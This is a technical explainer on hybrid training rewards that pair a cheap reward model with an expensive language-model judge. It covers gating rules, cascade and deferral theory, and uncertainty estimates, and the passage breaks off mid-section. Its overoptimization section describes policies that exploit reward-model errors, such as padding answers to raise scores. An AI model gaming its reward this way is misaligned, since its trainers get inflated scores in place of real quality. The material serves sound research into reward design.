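# Hybrid rewards that combine a cheap reward model with an expensive language-model judge

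## Cheap reward models, expensive judges and the reason to combine them

A hybrid reward combines two scorers to rate a language model's answers during training. A small network, the reward model, scores most answers using almost no compute. The judge, a large language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, uses far more, so developers run it only on the answers or training labels where they expect the extra compute to be worthwhile. Whether this works depends on how each scorer fails, which depends on how the training works.

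In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earned more. A program that plays Go gets its reward from the rules of the game, but most writing has no rules that can supply one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process without a predefined reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and appending the token produces the next state. The reward has to come from data.

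Reward models are usually trained on people's preferences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people preferred, and fit a reward model to those pairs. In the last stage, the language model, called the policy, writes several answers to each new prompt. The reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Answers from the current version of the policy are called on-policy samples. The objective also penalizes the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because the text tends to lose coherence without this penalty.

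### Scores from comparisons

A reward model outputs numbers, but its training data contain only verdicts of the form "this answer is better". The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first answer. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and to 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The network is typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number, so scoring an answer takes a single forward pass, about as much computation as reading the text and producing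 one token.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. As Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score doesn't change how well the model fits the preference data. A score of 4.5 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a score of 2 on another. A pairwise reward model avoids this ambiguity by reading both answers together and outputting how strongly it favors the first. It can also represent preferences that fit no single scale, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

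The missing zero does no harm in training, because several common algorithms need only differences too. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to preference training, the policy writes $K$ answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its own score minus the average score of the others. With $r_i$ as shorthand for the score of answer $i$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} r_j}{K-1} = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} (r_i - r_j)}{K-1}$$

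The right-hand side is an average of score differences, and any constant that depends on the prompt alone cancels. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

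For four answers with scores 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, and GRPO gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 100 to all four scores doesn't change either set of advantages. So a scorer that can only compare answers, and never assigns a number to any of them, is good enough to train on.

Because of the division in GRPO, a reward model that hardly separates the answers pushes the policy about as hard as one that separates them widely. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 produce practically the same advantages as the scores above, apart from the effect of a small constant that *OR Else* (2026) includes in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Some groups also give the policy nothing to learn from, whichever scorer is used. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with an answer key, reports that in 57%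 of groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Neither of the two rewards it compared gave the policy much to learn from in those groups.

### What the judge adds, and what it costs

A judge is a large language model instructed to grade answers. It reads the prompt, the answers and a rubric, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, which a simple text match extracts. It can compare two answers or score a single answer on a scale. The written reasoning helps on hard cases but accounts for most of the compute, since a language model needs one forward pass for every token it writes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *CAMEL* that one reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters wrote about 900 to 1,100 tokens per comparison.

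The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because $K$ answers form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which makes 2,016 pairs. If a judge wrote a thousand tokens per comparison, comparing every pair would take about two million tokens for one question. Scoring each answer separately would take 64 calls, which is still a lot for one training step on one prompt.

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from three public test sets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains items covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Accuracy is the share of items on which the chosen answer gets the higher score, so random guessing would get about 50%.

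*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt three correct answers and three subtly wrong ones. Each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed answer, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one makes nine comparisons. Accuracy is again the share of comparisons that the scorer gets right, reported separately for easy, normal and hard comparisons. The correct answer has the richer style in easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in normal ones, and the plainer style in hard ones.

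*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model for each of 350 difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Contradictory verdicts count as errors.

Liu and colleagues illustrate what "hard" means with three answers that explain Schrödinger's cat. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers.

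Xu and colleagues ran a pairwise reward model with 8 billion parameters and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as a judge, on the same items. Each scorer worked alone:

| Test set | Reward model, accuracy | Judge, accuracy | Reward model, time | Judge, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 92.3% | 107 s | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 88.1% | 518 s | 5,642 s |

The judge's advantage over the reward model varies widely by task, which the averages hide. On the ordinary chat items of RewardBench, the judge was no better than the reward model (95.5% against 95.8%), while on the mathematics items of RM-Bench it reached 95.7% against 59.5%. The basic case for a hybrid is that on many comparisons, using the judge would not improve accuracy.

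The tenfold difference in time is largely due to the server's request rate. The judge ran on a remote server that handled 200 requests a minute, so the 2,985 comparisons of RewardBench take about fifteen minutes however fast the model is. The gap in raw computation is presumably much wider.

### Distillation and its limits

If the judge is accurate but slow, developers can have it label many answer pairs once and then train a reward model on the labels. In the statistical terms of the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the judge's probability of preferring one answer replaces the human's, and the later steps stay the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes this as a form of distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The distilled reward model runs as fast as any other reward model, and developers need the judge only for the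 initial labeling.

The small network learns to agree with the judge on the labeled answers, which usually come from an early version of the policy. As training changes the policy, its new answers look less and less like the labeled ones, and the reward model becomes what *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calls "stale". *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data from the initial policy can leave the reward model wrong for later policies. The argument assumes that the network cannot represent the true reward exactly, so fitting it to early answers makes it accurate on those at the expense of others, including the ones the policy will write later.

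*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tried dropping the reward model and having the judge score each sample from 1 to 10 during training. This avoids the problem of a stale reward model, but the expensive judge then has to run on every sample.

### Overoptimization

Staleness might be tolerable if the reward model's errors fell at random. But training seeks out high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The policy gets the same encouragement either way. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. (Some definitions are narrower: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word for the regime where true reward actually declines.)

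Researchers had often seen the effect but had not measured it carefully, because human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way around the expense. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and watched both scores. The proxy score kept climbing; the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

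$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more labels led to better gold scores. The KL penalty was a disappointment, since it acted much like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

Their setup is effectively distillation, with a large model labeling and a small one learning from the labels, so the result bears directly on distilled reward models. It is also synthetic, because "true quality" is measured by another model. The same is true of a more recent case. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained on scorers that do not reason before scoring received ever higher rewards from those scorers while their scores from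 a gold-standard judge began to drop.

The decline does not always happen, at least over short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, which could check every sample against an answer key, found that its reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The experiment used one small policy and questions with definite answers, so it gives little reason to expect the same result in open-ended writing.

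All this limits what a developer can learn from a benchmark. Benchmarks are still useful, since Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on RM-Bench correlates strongly with the quality of the policies that reward models train. But the answers in a test set are fixed, while a policy's answers shift during training toward whatever the scorer overrates. If a hybrid does well on a fixed set, the developer still has to check that it trains a better policy.

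### Where to spend the judge calls

A developer whose budget covers judge calls for only some samples can use those calls to help compute the reward itself. The reward model scores every sample, and a rule called a gate determines which scores stand and which samples go to the judge. The judge's verdict then replaces or adjusts the reward model's score before the policy update. Xu and colleagues built a router of this kind that sends the judge pairs on which the reward model is uncertain.

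A hybrid system can also send the judge the highest-scoring samples, even when the reward model is confident about them. Training reinforces these answers most, so inflated scores do the most damage there. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent validation.

The judge can also label fresh on-policy samples for retraining the reward model, which later sections call relabeling. A verdict used for a single reward affects one update, while a label can improve the reward model's scores for every similar answer that follows, if the model generalizes correctly from it. The same verdict could be used both as a reward and as a label. Xu and colleagues mention feeding the judge's verdicts back into the reward model as a natural extension of their router, but did not build it.

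## When a judge call is worth paying for

A judge call is worth its cost when the judge correctly scores a sample that the reward model would have scored wrongly. On other samples, the call costs just as much but either leaves the score unchanged or replaces a good score with a bad one. Nobody knows in advance which samples the judge would correct, so a hybrid reward depends on how accurately its rule for calling the judge predicts them.

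### The parts of a hybrid reward

A hybrid reward consists of a cheap scorer, a judge and a gate. For a sample $x$, which can be one answer or a pair of answers to the same prompt, the cheap scorer returns $s_R(x)$ and the judge, if the system calls it, returns $s_J(x)$. The gate $g(x)$ equals 1 for samples that go to the judge and 0 for all others. The reward used in training is then

$$s(x) = \big(1-g(x)\big)\,s_R(x) + g(x)\,s_J(x).$$

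The gate can use the prompt, the answers and anything the cheap scorer outputs. It can't use the judge's verdict, since the point of the gate is to avoid paying for one. The escalated share $q$ is the fraction of samples with $g(x)=1$. If one cheap score costs $c_R$ and one judge call costs $c_J$, the average cost per sample is

$$C = c_R + q\,c_J.$$

The cheap scorer runs on every sample, so an escalated sample incurs the cost and delay of both models. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add up both money and delay along a cascade, which is any chain of models that passes uncertain cases from cheap models to expensive ones. A hybrid is cheaper than judging everything as long as the escalated share $q$ is below $1 - c_R/c_J$, where $c_R$ and $c_J$ are the costs per sample of the scorer and the judge. If the judge costs 100 times as much as the scorer, the hybrid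 saves money at any share below 99%, but if it costs only twice as much, the share must be below 50%.

Some other ways of combining scorers look similar but have no gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, trained a model for text and images on a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{rep}} + \tfrac12 \tilde R_{\text{rm}}$$

The reward sums terms for accuracy, format, repetition and a reward model's score, standardized across the answers to the same prompt. Every term applies to every sample, so adding a judge as another term would mean calling it for every sample.

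*Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "hybrid rewards" for a system that chooses the scorer by type of task. Automatic checks score mathematics and code, while a judge compares pieces of creative writing and labels each one preferred, tied or dispreferred. Because the scorer is chosen before the policy writes anything, the judge runs on all the creative writing, including comparisons that a small model could have settled.

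A developer can also skip the judge and lower the reward of any sample for which the reward model's score is uncertain. This discourages the policy from writing answers that the reward model can't score reliably, but it adds no information about them, so a good answer of an unfamiliar kind loses as much reward as a bad one.

### The line that a gate has to beat

The recovered share measures how much of the judge's advantage a hybrid keeps. With $A_R$, $A_J$ and $A_H$ for the accuracy of the cheap scorer, the judge and the hybrid, it is

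$$\rho = \frac{A_H - A_R}{A_J - A_R}.$$

A hybrid's recovered share is 0 if it does no better than its cheap reward model and 1 if it matches its judge. The formula can use another measure of quality instead of accuracy, such as the trained policy's win rate.

The simplest gate escalates each sample at random with probability $q$. Its expected accuracy is $(1-q)A_R + qA_J$, and putting this into the formula gives $\rho = q$. Randomly escalating 20% of the samples therefore recovers, on average, 20% of the judge's advantage. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) uses the same straight line as the baseline for cascades of language models. A recovered share means little without the escalated share, since a gate that recovers half of the advantage by escalating half of the samples does no better than random escalation.

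What puts a gate above the line is its choice of samples. Let $\Delta = A_J - A_R$ be the judge's advantage over all samples and $\Delta_{\text{esc}}$ its advantage on the escalated ones. The hybrid gains $q\,\Delta_{\text{esc}}$ over the cheap scorer, so

$$\rho = q\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{esc}}}{\Delta}.$$

The gate beats random escalation if the judge's advantage is larger on the escalated samples than overall, and does worse if it is smaller.

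The recovered share becomes unreliable when the two scorers are close. If the judge beats the cheap scorer by one percentage point on 1,000 pairs, the gap is ten pairs, and each pair moves the recovered share by ten points. The share can also exceed 100%, because a good gate can keep the cheap scorer's verdict on samples where it is right and the judge is wrong. Zellinger and Thomson report a cascade with a lower combined cost of computation and errors than its large model alone, even when they priced an error at up to $10,000. At that price the cost of computation hardly matters, so the cascade can't have been noticeably less accurate than the large model.

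### A worked example

Suppose a cheap scorer gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and a judge that costs 100 times as much gets 950 right. The gate sends the judge the 200 pairs where the cheap scorer's confidence is lowest. On those pairs, the cheap scorer is right 50% of the time and the judge 90%. The table gives the number of correct verdicts and includes a second judge with different strengths.

| | 200 doubtful pairs | Other 800 pairs | All 1,000 pairs |
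|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap scorer | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Judge | 180 | 770 | 950 |
| Second judge | 110 | 760 | 870 |

The hybrid judges 880 pairs correctly, 700 with the cheap scorer and 180 with the judge. That is 80 more than the cheap scorer gets right alone, or 53% of the judge's 150-pair advantage. If a cheap score costs one unit and a judge call costs 100, the hybrid costs $1 + 0.2 \times 100 = 21$ units per pair, or 21% of the cost of judging everything. Sending 200 randomly chosen pairs to the judge would cost the same and get 830 right.

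The second judge is right on only 55% of the doubtful pairs but on 95% of the rest. With this judge and the same cheap scorer and gate, the hybrid gets 700 + 110 = 810 pairs right, while random escalation would get 814. The gate is now worse than chance, even though it still picks out the pairs on which the cheap scorer fails most often. This is because the second judge improves on the cheap scorer by only five percentage points on those pairs, but would improve on it by 7.5 points on the 800 pairs that the gate doesn't escalate.

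The best gate ranks samples by how much larger the reward model's error is expected to be than the judge's. The reward model's uncertainty helps estimate only its own error, not the judge's. It is a good guide when the judge is accurate on the pairs where the reward model is uncertain, but a poor one when both are unreliable on the same pairs.

Bouchard derived an identity that puts numbers on the effect of shared difficulty. It uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless confidence signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. For two scorers, the hybrid's accuracy gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalated shares from 0 to 1, is

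$$A_R(1-A_R)\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_R-\tfrac12\big) - A_J(1-A_J)\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_J-\tfrac12\big).$$

$\mathrm{AUROC}_R$ measures how well the cheap scorer's confidence separates its own right verdicts from its wrong ones, and $\mathrm{AUROC}_J$ measures how well that same confidence separates the judge's. Because $\mathrm{AUROC}_J$ is subtracted, a signal is less valuable the better it predicts the judge's mistakes.

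If the confidence signal in the worked example only sorts pairs into doubtful and confident ones, $\mathrm{AUROC}_R$ is 0.69 with either judge. But $\mathrm{AUROC}_J$ rises from 0.61 to 0.78 when the second judge replaces the original, so the average gain over random escalation falls from 2.5 percentage points to −0.2. A developer who checked only how well the gate predicts the reward model's errors would miss this drop.

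Adding more models to a cascade also helps less when the same questions are hard for all of them. Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight language models on five question-answering and coding benchmarks, and simulated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.9. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, allowing a third model raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. When the scores also reflected difficulty common to all models, that gain disappeared, even though the AUROC was the same. With real confidence scores, cascades of more than two models did no better than two-model cascades in 118 of 135 comparisons, and gained at most 0.43 percentage points in the rest. These models answered questions instead of judging answers, but the result is a reason to start with one cheap scorer and one judge before adding a medium-sized judge between them.

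### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The theory behind gates goes back to at least 1970, when Chow gave a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a fixed loss $c$ below 0.5. If the most likely label has probability $p$, answering has an average loss of $1-p$, so the classifier should decline when $p \le 1-c$.

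Under Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$, the model answers only when its confidence is above 80%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 80% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4, so Chow's rule would send every pair with a smaller difference to the judge.

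The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed. In that study, which classified images from several remote sensors, using a separate threshold for each class gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections than a single threshold. A hybrid reward could similarly use one threshold for mathematics and another for chat.

Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every declined case, as if whoever handles it next were equally reliable on all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model detects skin cancer and can pass a case to a doctor. The model is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its uncertainty would pass them on. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should classify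 them itself despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that classification with rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the next decision-maker has the same loss on every example.

When only errors count, the classifier should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right on a case as the classifier's best label is, according to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, the data fall into two groups, and the expert is always right on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on all the data has to fit both groups and will probably separate the labels in neither. If it learns only the smaller group and defers on the larger, the system makes as few errors as possible.

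For a hybrid reward, this would mean training the reward model mainly on the pairs it will score itself, instead of adding a gate to a finished reward model. But the reward model would then be especially weak on the pairs meant for the judge, so any pair the gate failed to escalate would probably get a bad score.

### When the cheap scorer's doubt is enough

Most developers will start with a reward model and a judge that already exist. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analyze this situation for two fixed classifiers. Let $p_R(x)$ and $p_J(x)$ be the chances that the cheap scorer and the judge are right on sample $x$, and let $c$ be the price of a judge call, measured in errors. The best gate is

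$$g^*(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad p_J(x) - p_R(x) > c, \qquad g^*(x) = 0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose a judge call costs one cent and a wrong verdict does ten cents' worth of damage, so that $c = 0.1$. With the original judge of the worked example, escalation raises accuracy by 40 percentage points on the doubtful pairs and about nine on the others, so only the doubtful pairs are worth a call. If a wrong verdict does twenty cents' worth, $c$ falls to 0.05, every pair is worth a call, and the gate has no purpose. This is consistent with Zellinger and Thomson's finding that, for answering questions, a single large model was typically better than a cascade once an error cost as little as ten cents.

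Nobody has a dollar figure for the harm done by one wrong reward in a training run, so setting a fixed budget is more practical than choosing $c$ directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent under mild conditions, because each escalated share corresponds to some value of $c$. A developer who can afford to escalate 20% of the samples should send the judge the 20% with the largest expected gain. The gate's mistakes near the cutoff do little harm, since each one loses only the difference between the sample's expected gain and the cutoff.

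In practice, most gates use only $p_R$ and escalate when it is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this works as well as the best gate if ranking samples by $p_R$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_R - p_J$. This holds, for example, when the judge is equally reliable on every sample, even if it is imperfect. The result helps explain why simple confidence thresholds often do well and indicates where they should fail. The paper tests three such cases on image classification.

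In one experiment, a small network had learned all the categories in the ImageNet photo collection, while a larger one had seen every dog picture but few pictures of anything else. A gate passed pictures to the larger network when the small one was uncertain. This escalated difficult pictures of all kinds, including many on which the larger network did worse. A language-model judge can also be better than the reward model on only some kinds of input. The judge that Xu and colleagues tested had no advantage on ordinary chat, so the reward model's uncertainty about a pair of chat responses is a poor reason to call that judge.

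Another experiment assigned random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100, so both models could only guess on those classes. The small model's uncertainty was justified, but the gate used its budget on images that the larger model couldn't classify either. A hybrid reward faces the same problem when two answers are equally good or people disagree about which is better. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which the next section distinguishes from uncertainty due to missing data.

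The last experiment changed the mix of classes between training and testing. Some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence did not show where the larger model would do better. A reward model's inputs shift in a similar way during training, because the policy's answers change.

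Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained gates to predict the difference between the two models directly. They ran both models on held-out labeled images and scored each image +1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. A small network then learned to predict this score from the small model's output probabilities alone, so the gate could run without calling the larger model. These gates beat plain confidence in all three settings, but only slightly when the larger model was reliable throughout, and one overfitted badly when the larger model's mistakes were hard to predict.

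Bouchard's language-model experiments included gates with the same target. The table shows how many percentage points two-model cascades gained over the best single model available for the same budget. "Plain confidence" measures how concentrated the cheap model's token probabilities are, on average. The other two gates use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the response. One predicts whether the cheap model is right, and the other predicts the difference in correctness between the two models.

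| Benchmark | Plain confidence | Predicts cheap model's correctness | Predicts the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Among the embedding gates, predicting the difference was better on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Among the gates that used only token probabilities, the choice of target changed the results by at most about 0.6 points. A plausible reason is that token probabilities describe the cheap model's state but contain little about the subject of the question, which a gate would need to anticipate the other model's strengths. Still, plain confidence, which needs no training data, was the best of the three on MMLU and SimpleQA. In theory, a gate should predict the difference, but in practice the gain over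 a simple threshold is modest and uneven.

For a hybrid reward, such a gate would need pairs with trusted labels and scores from both scorers. It would also need more input than a reward score, which contains almost no information about the topic. Xu and colleagues' router uses only the reward model's uncertainty, but they list estimating the judge's uncertainty as a possible extension.

### What has to be true for a hybrid to work

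A hybrid is worthwhile only if the judge is better than the cheap scorer on the samples that reach it. Calls to a judge that is only as good are wasted, and calls to a worse one lower the quality of the reward. A higher average benchmark score doesn't show that the judge is better on those samples, as the second judge in the worked example showed. Even strong judges make many errors, and no gate can correct a pair that both scorers get wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts on about 78% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

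The argument also depends on having a cheap signal that predicts where the judge will help. Without one, the hybrid does no better than choosing cases for the judge at random. Sending it 20% of cases then recovers 20% of its advantage for slightly more than 20% of its cost, so the added accuracy costs about as much as it would from the judge alone. The most obvious signal is the probability a model assigns to its own verdict, and it can be uninformative. When Jung and colleagues used the small language model Mistral-7B to compare chatbot answers, this probability had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than chance. For GPT-4 it was 0.642. Reward models are a different kind of scorer, and later sections report how much of the judge's advantage gates have recovered with them.

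A signal of uncertainty can also pick out pairs that people disagree about, and a more expensive judge can't resolve that disagreement. Jung and colleagues built a cascade of judges that could leave a pair undecided, and then collected several human verdicts on each pair. On average, 82% of the annotators sided with the majority on the undecided pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs that the cascade decided.

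Finally, the gate must add little to the total cost. The formula for $C$ omits the cost of estimating uncertainty, which is fine if the estimate comes from the same forward pass as the score. Jung and colleagues used a more expensive method that prompts each judge several times, with different example verdicts, and averages the probabilities. With one prompt per judge, their cascade decided 61% of the pairs at 66% of the cost of asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With five prompts, it decided 63% of the pairs at 285% of that cost. Xu and colleagues measure their router's cost by the number of judge calls. They say their uncertainty method adds little computation, but they suggest that future comparisons count total computation, including the gate's.

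## How a reward model can signal that it is unsure

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that the first of two answers is better either because the answers are equally good or because its training data did not prepare it to compare them. For two equally good poems, 50% is correct, because about half of readers would choose each one. The model may also predict 50% for a valid proof and an invalid one from a branch of mathematics that its training data did not cover, but that prediction is only a guess.

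The doubt about the poems is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many preferences developers collect. More examples from that branch of mathematics would reduce the doubt about the proofs, which is epistemic uncertainty. Xu and colleagues designed their router to respond to epistemic uncertainty. A strong judge may have the relevant knowledge or be able to check the proofs line by line, so it can replace a guess with the right answer. For the poems, equal scores are already correct because they don't push the policy toward either one. The judge can either report a tie, which leaves the reward unchanged, or pick a winner by its own preference, which makes the reward worse.

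A single probability can't tell the two cases apart, but a set of plausible models can. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure the uncertainty of reward models, uses a standard decomposition of the variance. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability of $Y=1$ according to a model with parameters $\theta$. Many parameter settings fit the same training data, so $\theta$ is itself uncertain, and

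$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The epistemic term is large when plausible models contradict each other, and the aleatoric term is large when each of them predicts a close call. With four hypothetical models, the two cases might look like this:

| | Probabilities from the four models | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
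|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Proofs | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The average probability and the total variance are the same in both rows, so a gate that relied on either would be as likely to escalate the poems as the proofs.

Some reward models output a variance along with each score. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) interprets this variance as ambiguity in the human data, so escalating the answers with the highest variance would mostly send the judge matters of taste.

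### The margin between two verdicts

The simplest signal is the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. For a language model that answers "A" or "B", Zhu and colleagues define the margin as

$$c(x) = \big|\log P(\mathrm{A}\mid x) - \log P(\mathrm{B}\mid x)\big|.$$

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula provides the same quantity, because the difference between its two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one response is better than the other. Computing the margin requires no extra forward pass beyond the one that produces the verdict. Zhu and colleagues let their model stop after its first verdict if the margin is at least 5, which corresponds to odds of 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%. On a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, they found that a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose sharply with the margin and that its errors clustered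 at small margins.

The margin doesn't show where the doubt comes from. It is small for the two poems, where a judge can add little, but it may well be large for the proofs, because nothing in training pushes it toward zero on unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues' reward model also outputs a margin, but they treat it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and base their gate on a separate number.

Margins can also be unreliable on familiar text. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data usually record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which makes the trained model's probabilities less accurate. The paper recommends keeping the annotator's confidence in the label and training the model to minimize the squared difference between its predicted probability and that label. This would suit a distilled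 reward model, since a judge can state its confidence with each verdict.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train for the same task from different random starting points. If $r_k(x,y)$ is the score from member $k$ and $\bar r(x,y)$ is the average over all $K$ members, their disagreement is the standard deviation

$$u_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

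The ensemble members should give similar scores where the training data determine the right score. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A full ensemble needs $K$ models in memory and $K$ forward passes per answer. Lighter versions share one large network and train only a small output layer, or a small set of add-on weights called a LoRA adapter, for each member. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, each time with different randomly chosen parts switched off.

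Disagreement within a small ensemble is a noisy signal of uncertainty. According to Hahami and colleagues, the variance estimated from $K$ models has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71% for five models and 20% for 51. A gate that ranks samples by the disagreement of five models will therefore send some samples to the judge by chance.

Researchers have mostly used disagreement to lower rewards, not to call a judge. Hahami and colleagues show that the common rules for doing so are limits or approximations of one formula,

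$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ controls the caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score and a very small one gives the lowest score. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 3 and the other two at −1. The average is 2.2, the lowest score is −1, and $\beta = 1$ gives 0.54. None of these numbers reveals whether the eight or the two are right, while a judge may be able to find out.

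### Distance from the training data

A reward model can also measure how far a new input is from its training examples. Xu and colleagues do this with a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a method from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). They add it to their pairwise reward model, which turns the prompt and both answers into a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. Distances between these lists are useful only if the network maps different texts to different lists.

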